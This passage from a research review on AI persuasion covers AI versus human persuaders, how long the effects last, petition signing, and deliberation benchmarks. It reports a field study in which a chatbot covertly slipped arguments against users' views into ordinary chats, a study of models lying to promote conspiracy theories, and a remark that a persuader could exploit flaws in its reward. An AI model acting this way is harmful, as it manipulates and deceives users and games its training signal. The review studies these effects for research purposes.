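The evidence that the new simulator resembles people is mixed. A model judge gave its conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the ordinary simulator. But the two simulators' final beliefs were about equally far from those of people who had started from similar positions, with average errors of 14.3 and 14.5 points. This comparison used only one proposition.

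*Ψ-Bench* (2026) has a similar weakness because it relies on a model judge to validate its simulated persuadees. A persuader talked to real people and to simulations based on their profiles, and the judge gave both sets of conversations comparable scores. If the judge can't detect real opinion change, comparable scores don't show that the simulations' stated opinions change as people's opinions do.

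### Predicting the shift

A model can predict opinion change without imitating the person being persuaded. Shen and colleagues gave four models each conversation from their experiment and the person's opening rating, then asked them to predict the final rating. The correlation between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far better than the scores for manipulation. Adding the person's age, personality and other details made little difference.

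The typical error (the root mean square) was still 20 to 22 points, while the actual shifts had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average shift for every participant would have done almost as well. The opening rating may also account for some of the correlation, because of regression to the mean.

Averaging over many conversations cancels random errors but leaves any consistent bias. On average, GPT-4o predicted shifts 1.3 points too low, and Llama 3.1 70B predicted shifts 2.8 points too high. These biases are comparable in size to the 2.3 points by which the information strategy beat a basic instruction in the 707-issue project.

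Training a predictor on real outcomes may work better. The most useful test so far is the 707-issue project, where replies chosen by a trained predictor persuaded real people more, at least for open models. A predictor's success also depends on which outcome it predicts. In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026), predictors for conversations about charity did better than chance at predicting the amount donated and changes of mind, but not agreement to donate.

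Models can also predict the result of a whole experiment by answering as each of its participants. Hoq and Weninger (2026, *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*) did this for a survey experiment on how accurate people think information is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects but did not reliably reproduce their size. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026, *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*) also reproduced the direction of effects in three foreign-policy experiments. They recommend using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people.

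### Safe uses of an automatic score

It is sensible to use model scores to choose messages for a human trial, because a mistake only wastes a place in the trial. Even a weak score can help. If the true effects of ten drafts had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, as in the 2024 study of message variation, picking the best draft with perfect knowledge would gain about 5.2 points over picking at random. A score with a correlation of 0.4 with the true effects would gain about 2.1 points, and one with a correlation of 0.14 would gain about 0.7. These gains depend on the correlation across messages, which researchers have rarely measured.

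Automatic scores are also suitable for questions about the text itself, such as whether it argues the assigned side, contains insults or attempts to persuade at all. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* uses a model to judge whether other models try to persuade a simulated user on harmful topics. The simulated user doesn't have to react realistically, because the study doesn't measure whether the attempts work.

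An automatic score can't yet replace a human trial for estimating how many points a message will move opinion, or for ranking models whose effects are close. A small human trial can correct a predictor's average. If the predictor gives an average of 12 points for 1,000 messages, and people who read a random 50 of them move 5 points less than predicted on average, the corrected average is 7. But subtracting 5 from every prediction doesn't change their order, so it can't fix mistakes in the ranking.

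Training a persuader to maximise an automatic score is riskier than using the score to select drafts, because the persuader can learn to exploit any flaw in the score. For example, a model rewarded for changing the opinion of an ordinary simulated persuadee could learn just to repeat itself.

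## Comparisons with human persuaders

In early experiments, neither language models nor human persuaders were consistently more persuasive. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*, combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). On a 0–100 scale with a standard deviation of 28, that is about half a point, with an interval from 1.3 points in favour of people to 2.6 points in favour of models.

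This average combines very different comparisons. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, and some wrote a single message while others held a conversation, on topics from politics and vaccination to quiz questions. The human persuaders also differed. Bai and colleagues used lay writers and cautioned that political consultants might do better, while the vaccination study used messages from a public health authority and asked readers only how effective the messages seemed. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about 76% of the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments and the rest is due to chance.

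Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain those differences by the type of model, the format and the topic. None of the three had a clear effect alone. In an equation with all three, the models did better against people in conversations than in single messages, by 0.49 standard deviations, and better on health than on politics. But the same equation implies that GPT-3 did better against people than GPT-4 did, which is hard to believe. That estimate comes from comparing one study of GPT-3's vaccination messages with one study of GPT-4's health stories, because no other studies of the two models share both a topic and a format. Hölbling and colleagues warn that 12 results are too few for an equation with so many terms.

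The meta-analysis's literature search ended in May 2025, so its results describe an earlier generation of models. It also provides little evidence about professional persuaders. In the fairer half of the comparison with political consultants, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the consultants.

### Debates and quizzes against other participants

Two of the seven studies had models compete against people in live conversation. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, organised 600 ten-minute debates among 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. A computer randomly assigned each participant a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent could see personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

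GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, compared with a human who lacked that information (95% interval 26% to 161%). The study's best-known figure, that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, is the same odds of 1.812 to 1 expressed as a probability (1.812 / 2.812), and it excludes cases in which the two were equally persuasive. Without personal information, GPT-4's odds were 22% higher than a human's, but the interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher.

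Salvi and colleagues originally reported that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Their *Author Correction* (2026) fixed a calculation error, and the difference is no longer significant (p = 0.07). The debates therefore show that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than people without it, but not that the information was the reason. The corrected result is closer to that of the 707-issue project, in which personal information added less than half a point.

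The debate format also makes the result hard to compare with others. Participants had to defend an assigned side, and in every condition except the one with a well-informed GPT-4, they tended to end up agreeing more with that side. An opponent therefore had to overcome people's own arguments as well as their earlier opinions. GPT-4 did so with less text than human opponents wrote, because its instructions limited it to one or two sentences per stage.

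In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuaders were arguing for, which was sometimes wrong. Of the 1,242 participants, 354 acted as persuaders. Earlier citations list the study under Schoenegger and colleagues.

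When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for an answer, quiz takers chose it 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% when a person did. Claude's lead was 3.5 percentage points for correct answers and 10.3 for wrong ones. Accuracy was 70% among people who took the quiz alone, 62% on questions where a person argued for the wrong answer, and 55% where Claude did.

Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question but shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer, which suggests that people learned to distrust it. A study that measures one conversation per person would miss this decline. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first experiment (62.6% versus 59.3% on the question types the two experiments shared).

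The human persuaders in both studies were ordinary participants, so the results are weak evidence about experts. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested an older open model, Llama 3.1 405B, against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates. Five raters judged each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21. It scored higher than the human debaters on clarity, confidence and formality, but no higher on convincingness or evidence. The raters were an audience choosing a winner, so the result measures debating skill.

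### Laypeople, canvassers and champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026, revised November 2026) reports the largest test against expert persuaders. Its four UK experiments include 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers wanted human persuaders skilled enough that nobody could attribute the result to weak opponents.

The first group of human persuaders consisted of 132 crowd workers chosen to represent the UK population, who earned £12 an hour and a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth. To find better persuaders, the researchers ran a separate three-week tournament in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations. About the top tenth qualified, and 87 of them took part in the main experiment. These selected laypeople earned £24 an hour, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did relative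 to the AI.

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted for the policy positions they expected to argue best, and everyone else argued the same positions. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and earned £140 an hour. Their median experience was about 10,000 conversations. In all the groups except the random laypeople, the best four persuaders won prizes of £250 to £1,000.

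The table shows each group's effect on agreement compared with a neutral chat, and how much larger the AI's effect was, both in points out of 100.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | Four days' notice and about 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
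| Elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research and about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. No individual human matched it either. The highest individual estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the first two studies. The debater's estimate is deliberately cautious, because the statistical method pulls each person's result toward the group average to allow for luck in a small number of conversations.

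Skill made little difference among the human persuaders. World-class debaters beat selected crowd workers by only 1.1 points, even though the debaters prepared far more. Within each group, the typical difference between persuaders was under one point after the researchers allowed for chance. Persuasive talent may vary less than people think, or typing short messages to a stranger may give talent little chance to show. In the second case, the experiment would understate what experts can do elsewhere.

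### Coaching the debaters

If the AI had won through better technique, experts might learn from it, as board game players have learned from programs that beat them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 43 of the debaters, who spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could chat with the AI, read its instructions and reread their own conversations, each marked with how far it had moved the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in those conversations.

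The debaters then argued the same positions again. Their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more factual claims, about 1.6 more per conversation. This implies an increase from roughly 3 claims to 4.6, still far below the AI's 37 or so. The coached debaters moved opinion by 9.7 points, the largest human effect in the project, but the 1.0-point improvement could have been due to chance.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters was 4.1 points (2.5 to 5.7), about a third smaller than its 6.0-point lead over the uncoached debaters within the first study alone. The debaters' improvement accounts for only 1.0 of the 1.9 points of difference. The other 0.9 must come from a slightly smaller AI effect in the second study, which is unrelated to coaching.

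Eight hours is also a short time to change habits that debaters had built over an average of nine years. The result shows that experts can't quickly copy the AI's advantage in this setting, but the study didn't test what they could achieve after a year of practice with feedback on every conversation.

### Slowing the AI down

The other test restricted the length and speed of the AI's replies. Debaters in the first study took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, so the researchers made the AI write replies of about that length and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. With these limits, the AI's estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's.

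This is the strongest evidence of where the advantage comes from, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the slow or the normal AI. Both used the same models and strategy. If the normal AI's lead had come from choosing better arguments or having a more agreeable manner, much of it should have survived in shorter messages.

People's ratings of the conversations support the same conclusion. The limits lowered ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned by about 12 points each. Ratings of how understood people felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. People also found the slow AI more human-like.

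However, the experiment changed length and speed together, so its results don't show which one mattered. Long pauses may have let people's attention wander, whatever the messages contained. Costello and colleagues' short version of GPT-4, which replied without such delays, was no less persuasive than the ordinary one, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Repeating the UK experiment with short, instant replies would help separate the effects of length and speed.

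### What the claim counts add

Hackenburg and colleagues think speed and length matter because they let the AI give people more information. To test this, they predicted each person's final opinion from the number of factual claims in the conversation and whether the persuader was human. They used the logarithm of the number of claims, so going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40.

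If the claims account for the AI's lead, human and AI persuaders should do equally well when the analysis adjusts for claims. They roughly did, and the difference was not distinguishable from zero with or without the slow AI. With the slow AI excluded, humans were an estimated 0.9 points less persuasive than an AI making the same number of claims (interval from 3.0 less to 1.1 more). With it included, they were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive (0.1 less to 3.0 more).

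This fits the volume explanation but doesn't prove it. As in the 707-issue project, the researchers didn't randomly assign the number of claims, so length or confidence could explain part of the pattern. A participant who asks a lot of questions will draw out more claims and may also be easier to persuade. The equation's estimate of the claims' effect includes all of these influences.

The number of claims alone does not explain one comparison within the project. The slow AI still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made fewer than 5, yet the AI was no more persuasive than they were. If the AI became less persuasive because it made fewer claims, the debaters should have been even less persuasive. Either the debaters chose better claims, or they had some other strength that made up for making fewer.

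The quiz experiment suggests that confidence might matter too. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and human persuaders about 14, but when Liu and colleagues analysed several features of the writing together, length no longer clearly explained Claude's lead. Words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally", explained a small part of it. That analysis has the same weakness as the claim counts, because nobody randomly assigned the wording. Certainty may also be more persuasive in a quiz, where answers are either right or wrong, than in an argument about the monarchy.

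Volume is still the best single explanation for the UK results, because both a randomised test and correlations support it. It would also help explain why GPT-4, limited to one or two sentences at a time, did not clearly beat people in Salvi and colleagues' debates when it had no personal information.

### Raising money for charity

In the fourth UK experiment, participants had a conversation of about ten minutes and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The experiment used donations because changing a rating costs participants nothing. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

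In the revised results, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus, or about 21p per person, compared with a neutral chat. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. The June version of the paper gave 17.2 and 6.4 points. The AI was about three times as effective in both versions, but that ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be close to zero. The June interval for their effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points. The difference between the two effects is more reliable. The June version estimated it at 10.8 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

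According to the June figures, the share of people who donated was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and donors gave 12.9p more on average. The second figure is harder to interpret because the people who donated after talking to the AI may differ from those who donated after talking to a canvasser.

The experiment shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond opinion ratings, but it is weaker evidence about fundraising as a business. People were giving away money they had just received, and nobody could give more than £1. At the canvassers' hourly rate, ten minutes of conversation cost about £23 and raised less than 7p. No charity would work this way, so the results don't predict what the AI or the canvassers would raise from people giving their own money.

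### A medium that favours fast writers

All conversations in the UK experiments took place in text. A human persuader who writes 54 words in 95 seconds produces about 34 words a minute, including the time spent reading and thinking. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so human persuaders could say several times as much in a spoken conversation of the same length. An AI speaking at a normal pace would need about two minutes to say one of its 294-word replies. If the AI's lead comes mainly from the number of words it produces, much of that lead might disappear over the telephone.

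Speech also lets people use tone of voice and, face to face, body language. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these may matter less than expected, because earlier research found that political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text and that adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations made them no more persuasive. The argument that humans would compete better with AI in speech therefore depends more on pace than on warmth. No experiment described here has tested it by comparing human and AI persuaders in speech.

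The chat software also limited the human persuaders by blocking copying and pasting, so that nobody could use AI-written text, and by preventing them from typing while they waited for a reply. A debater who had prepared a paragraph on assisted dying had to retype it for each new person, whereas professional campaigners who work by text message can normally send prepared answers.

The persuadees were paid, which gave them a reason to stay for a quarter of an hour and read replies of nearly 300 words, which many people would abandon in ordinary life. They also didn't know the human persuaders, who therefore had no reputation or friendship to draw on. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

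### Fair comparisons for different purposes

Whether these limits make the comparison unfair depends on what it is meant to measure. Testing who argues better, word for word, requires giving both sides the same space and time. The slowed AI comes closest to this test, and it tied with the coached debaters. The AI's lead at its ordinary speed is also a real result, because these models can write quickly and someone who deploys one has no reason to slow it down.

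A campaign deciding whether to replace its text-messaging team needs a different experiment, in which the AI works at full speed and the staff have their prepared answers and usual software, including any AI suggestions. The campaign would also need to compare costs, because an AI that was only as persuasive as the staff could still be the better choice if it were much cheaper. A 14-minute conversation costs about £33 in wages at the canvassers' rate and £2.80 at the random laypeople's rate. A campaign that relies on doorstep visits would learn little from either text experiment and should compare in-person canvassing with whatever AI contact it could realistically offer.

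For a charity, a fair comparison between human persuaders and language models measures the money each raises after costs from people who haven't agreed in advance to a conversation. It should also account for regular gifts and later cancellations, since a persuader who wins many reluctant donors may lose them within months.

Measuring AI's effect on public opinion requires comparing it with whatever it replaces, which might be a campaign leaflet or a conversation with a well-informed friend. Many people would otherwise have heard no argument at all. For them, the relevant figure is the AI's full effect compared with a neutral chat, regardless of how well a champion debater might have done.

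## Whether the measured change lasts and affects behaviour

A person who rates a policy at 40, talks to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then rates it at 52 may have changed their mind. They may also have noticed which side the chatbot was on, guessed that the researchers hoped it would succeed, and given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Researchers call this a demand effect. A control group doesn't remove it, because a neutral chat about dogs gives no hint of which answer the researchers want.

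The arguments may also just be fresh in memory. Someone who has read 37 claims for a policy and none against it will think of reasons to support it more easily than reasons to oppose it, until the memory fades. Inattentive answering could also create an effect, if people barely read the question and agree with whatever they last heard. Random clicks would only weaken an effect, since they affect both groups alike.

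These explanations predict different results if researchers ask again months later. By then there is no chatbot to agree with and few people will remember which side it took, so politeness and inattention should no longer affect the answers. Fresh arguments should lose their influence within days or weeks. If people changed their minds, some of the shift should remain, though perhaps not all, because they can change their minds back after hearing the other side. A shift that lasts for months is therefore good evidence of a real change, though one that fades may also have been sincere. Short delays are less informative because a participant who remembers answering 52 last week may repeat it to seem consistent.

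Some of the immediate results are evidence against demand effects as the main explanation. In the 2026 experiments, the human persuaders and the AI argued for the same positions, so participants probably felt similar pressure to please, yet the AI moved them further. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people the chatbot's instructions, its effect halved. People eager to oblige should have moved further once they knew its goal. Neither result rules out a demand effect of a few points in every condition.

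### Who returns for a follow-up

Follow-up surveys lose participants, sometimes half of them. In the experiment reported in *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), Americans talked to AI avatars about sustainable products. It began with 576 people and had 287 about two months later. The loss matters if the people who return differ from those who don't.

Suppose a conversation moves half the participants by 20 points and the other half not at all, for an average of 10. Two months later, those who moved have kept 8 of their 20 points, so the average across all participants is 4. If 80% of those who moved return for the follow-up survey but only 40% of the others do, the average shift among those who return is 5.3. A researcher who divides that by the original 10 will report that 53% of the effect lasted, when the true figure is 40%.

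Measuring the immediate and later effects in the same people fixes this error. The people who returned had an immediate average shift of 13.3, so their later shift of 5.3 is 40% of that. But this method doesn't help if people whose opinions have drifted back are the least likely to return. Equal return rates don't rule this out, because people in two groups can return at the same rate for different reasons.

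### From one week to ten months

*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, measured the same people's opinions immediately after a short chat with GPT-3.5 and again after 1, 7 and 18 weeks. GPT-3.5 argued that people should be able to buy and sell kidneys legally, while controls wrote a paragraph about their own view. Of the 632 participants, 350 remained at the end.

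Compared with the controls, the people who had talked to the model became more favourable by 0.42 standard deviations at first, 0.26 after a week, 0.14 after seven weeks and 0.13 after 18 weeks. The last two differences were not statistically significant. Sheen nevertheless concludes that the change lasted, because the people who had talked to the model were still more favourable than at the start (4.27 versus 3.95 on a nine-point scale), while the controls were not. That doesn't test whether the two groups differed, and with only about 85 controls left, the direct comparison between them could easily have missed a small lasting effect.

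A finding of no detectable decay can be just as inconclusive. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that a conversation with an AI raised people's intellectual humility scores by 0.187 points and that the gain was the same two weeks later, but the interval around the change between the two measurements is wide enough to include a loss of about half the effect. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports a follow-up after about two weeks, with only 47 people, and recommends studies lasting months or years.

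The 707-issue project gives firmer evidence on political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from its first study after one month and found that 36% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. An immediate effect of about 10 points would have shrunk to roughly 4.

Changes in conspiracy beliefs seem to last longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction had not shrunk two months later. Perhaps a person who learns that a specific piece of evidence is false has little reason to believe it again, whereas opponents of a carbon tax keep hearing arguments against it.

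The effects of factual corrections can weaken over time. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI dialogue with a textbook passage for correcting common misconceptions. The dialogue worked better at first, but its advantage had shrunk two months later. Both groups still held more accurate beliefs than the controls. One explanation in the paper is that the dialogue made the corrections easy to follow without making people think harder about them. Another is that the effect of any single lesson may wear off.

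The longest follow-up is for the 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 people, about 69% of those in the three attitude studies, rated the same policies again, most of them after about ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

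The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but they checked whether dropout could have biased it. People returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. The AI's lead also held when the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who dropped out, and when they calculated bounds for the effect of dropout. These checks concern the AI's lead over human persuaders, but the 1.9-point effect also depends on who returned from the control group.

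The table shows how much of each immediate effect remained. The kidney figures follow from the standard deviations above.

| Delay | Subject | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | Kidney markets | 62% |
| 1 month | UK policies | 36% to 42% |
| 7 weeks | Kidney markets | 33%, not distinguishable from zero |
| 2 months | Conspiracy theories | About 100% |
| 18 weeks | Kidney markets | 31%, not distinguishable from zero |
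| 5 to 10 months | UK policies, AI persuaders | 14% |
| 5 to 10 months | UK policies, human persuaders | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |

The two results on AI persuasion about UK policies suggest that opinions drift back quickly at first and then more slowly. If people lost 60% of the remaining shift every month, only about 1% would be left after five months and far less after ten. The 14% estimate is imprecise, and the two projects used different models, but even the lower end of the estimate's interval is about 3%.

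Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattention or a wish to please cannot easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it barely applies to the 11 points that faded, which could have reflected politeness, arguments still fresh in memory, or real changes of mind that people later reversed.

Remembering the arguments doesn't seem to explain which shifts last. In a second experiment, Sheen asked people to recall an argument the chatbot had made a week earlier. Accurate recall did not predict a change of attitude, but describing the conversation as vivid did. If people had shifted only because the arguments were fresh in their minds, those who remembered them best should have kept more of the shift. The vividness result is harder to interpret, because a conversation that changed someone's mind may seem more vivid afterwards.

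Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the AI's effect faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. Faster fading was plausible because the AI's long, rapid replies left people little time to think of counterarguments, and psychologists have long argued that opinions last longer when people form them through careful thought.

All these follow-ups measured how much of the effect of one or two short conversations remained. A chatbot that people use every week could renew its effect, although the one that Velez and colleagues tested over eight weeks had little effect.

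### Signing petitions and giving money

Opinions matter to a campaign mainly because they affect what people do. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether talking with a model could lead people to act, using 14,779 adults in Britain in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant in the treatment group talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and pig welfare. Controls chatted about a non-political topic such as artificial sweeteners.

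To sign the petition, participants who said they were willing had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind it. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. In the first study, participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of a cash bonus to the organisation, or about 8p each. That was much less than the 21p the AI raised for Save the Children, but in that experiment the AI was asking for money. When participants could earn more for the organisation by clicking a button up to 100 times, the conversations added only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

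A real signature is better evidence than a rating, because participants who only want to please the researchers would have to give a campaign group their email address. But the measured effect also includes any effect of being asked to sign. The model urged the treatment group to sign for several minutes, while the control group heard about the petition only in the survey. A short reminder without arguments might have produced some of the same signatures, but the experiments didn't include one.

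Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most petition signatures, comparing 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study and eight persuasion strategies in the second. The correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 in the first study and 0.18 in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

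These correlations are very uncertain because there are so few conditions. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a moderately strong relationship is still possible. Chance errors in the estimates also pull a correlation toward zero, and the eight strategies differed by only 7.5 percentage points in their effect on signing. The correlations compare averages for whole conditions, so they cannot show whether individuals who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

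Other results support the idea that opinion and action respond to different things. In both studies, the conditions in which people said they had learned more also changed opinions more (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15 and −0.16). The information strategy raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, the smallest increase of the eight strategies. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

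Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the political distinction between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Someone who already strongly opposes facial recognition does not need persuading but may never have signed a petition against it. A check suggested that a ceiling effect did not explain the pattern.

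A study that measures only opinions could miss people whom a chatbot led to act. It is unknown how far this extends to voting, because signing a petition takes only a minute and the participants were already at a screen in a paid study.

Effects on behaviour may not last either. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate to Save the Children. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' earlier conversations had a detectable effect on this decision. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 percentage points in the AI's favour, with an interval from −2.2 to 5.0. This is discouraging for a charity that wants regular donors. But a short-lived effect can still have lasting results if it occurs when someone is deciding whether to donate or sign a petition, because the donation or signature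 still counts after the effect fades.

### Whether a shift is an improvement

A lasting change of opinion can leave a person better or worse informed. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue either for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. Models that were allowed to lie could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that promoted the theories as more informative than those that debunked them.

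Debunking produced more large changes of belief than promotion did, and a later correction could reverse the effect of promotion. When participants wrote mock social media posts, debunking made the posts much better, while promotion hardly affected them. Promotion is therefore another case in which people's beliefs changed but their behaviour hardly did. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories.

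Correcting a belief doesn't necessarily make someone a better judge of the next claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people repeatedly discussed true and false items with a chatbot over four weeks. They judged the items better with its help, but when they judged further items alone later in the same session, their accuracy fell from week to week. The paper attributes this decline at least partly to dependence on the AI or tiredness.

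Fact-checking can test a conspiracy theory but cannot settle whether people should support a wealth tax. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose judging shifts in policy opinion by comparing them with those seen in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answers policy questions, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the same questions again. The researchers treat similar shifts after conversations with a model as initial evidence that the model's influence is legitimate.

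In one study, 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six models, which had no instruction to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants spent about ten minutes discussing a set of proposals, drawn from 65 that had appeared in four American polls between 2019 and 2023. The rest talked about travel. Across the proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain it.

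Deliberation in the polls had brought people's views closer together and narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but conversations with the models left that gap almost unchanged. Views became slightly more spread out after these conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that models may agree with their users more readily than a fellow citizen from another party would, but they did not test this.

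The benchmark assumes that a fair process produces better opinions, whatever those opinions are. People who disagree about wealth taxes can therefore accept the same standard, but only if they trust the process. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of briefing materials and experts involves some bias. They also note that the ideal behind the benchmark comes from Western liberal democracy and that polls go out of date, which is why they left out immigration. More than half of the 65 proposals concerned how chatbots should behave, a subject on which the models might have an unusual influence.

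Matching the direction of a poll is also weak evidence about how the change came about. If deliberation made people favour solar power, a misleading advertisement for solar panels would move them the same way. Because the models in this experiment acted as discussion partners, the result doesn't apply to a chatbot instructed to persuade people, which will push toward its assigned side regardless of where deliberation would have led. When a model and a poll disagree, the model may be right, for example because it has information that the citizens lacked. Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend investigating large disagreements one at a time and advise against training models to match the polls.

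## Persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

A chatbot can change people's opinions on a subject only if the subject comes up. Survey experiments ensure that it does by paying every participant to discuss it. Outside a study, the average change in public opinion is roughly the share of people who have a persuasive conversation multiplied by its effect on them. If 2% of voters discuss a policy with a chatbot that moves each of them 10 points, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.2 points.

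### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

In the summer of 2026, Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use a new chatbot. The researchers had built it to resemble ChatGPT or Claude, with web search, voice conversations and a daily news digest. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and participants could import their preferences from the chatbot they already used.

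For the first four weeks, participants got used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning a trip. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of two versions for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the researchers covertly instructed the chatbot to add one or two sentences against the user's existing view of universal basic income when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. The chatbot was to do this at most once per conversation, and only where the subject fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people used an unmodified chatbot. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

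In the final survey, participants rated three statements about basic income, had a short chat and rated the statements again. For 632 of the people who had used the unmodified chatbot, the chatbot in this chat openly argued against their view. Everyone else chatted about autumn. The first ratings therefore show the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, and the second show the effect of one open conversation.

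| Effect | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to basic income, in SD (95% interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Yes/no support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |
| Feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in SD | 0.13 | 1.55 |
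| Feeling that the chatbot was biased, in SD | 0.12 | 1.28 |

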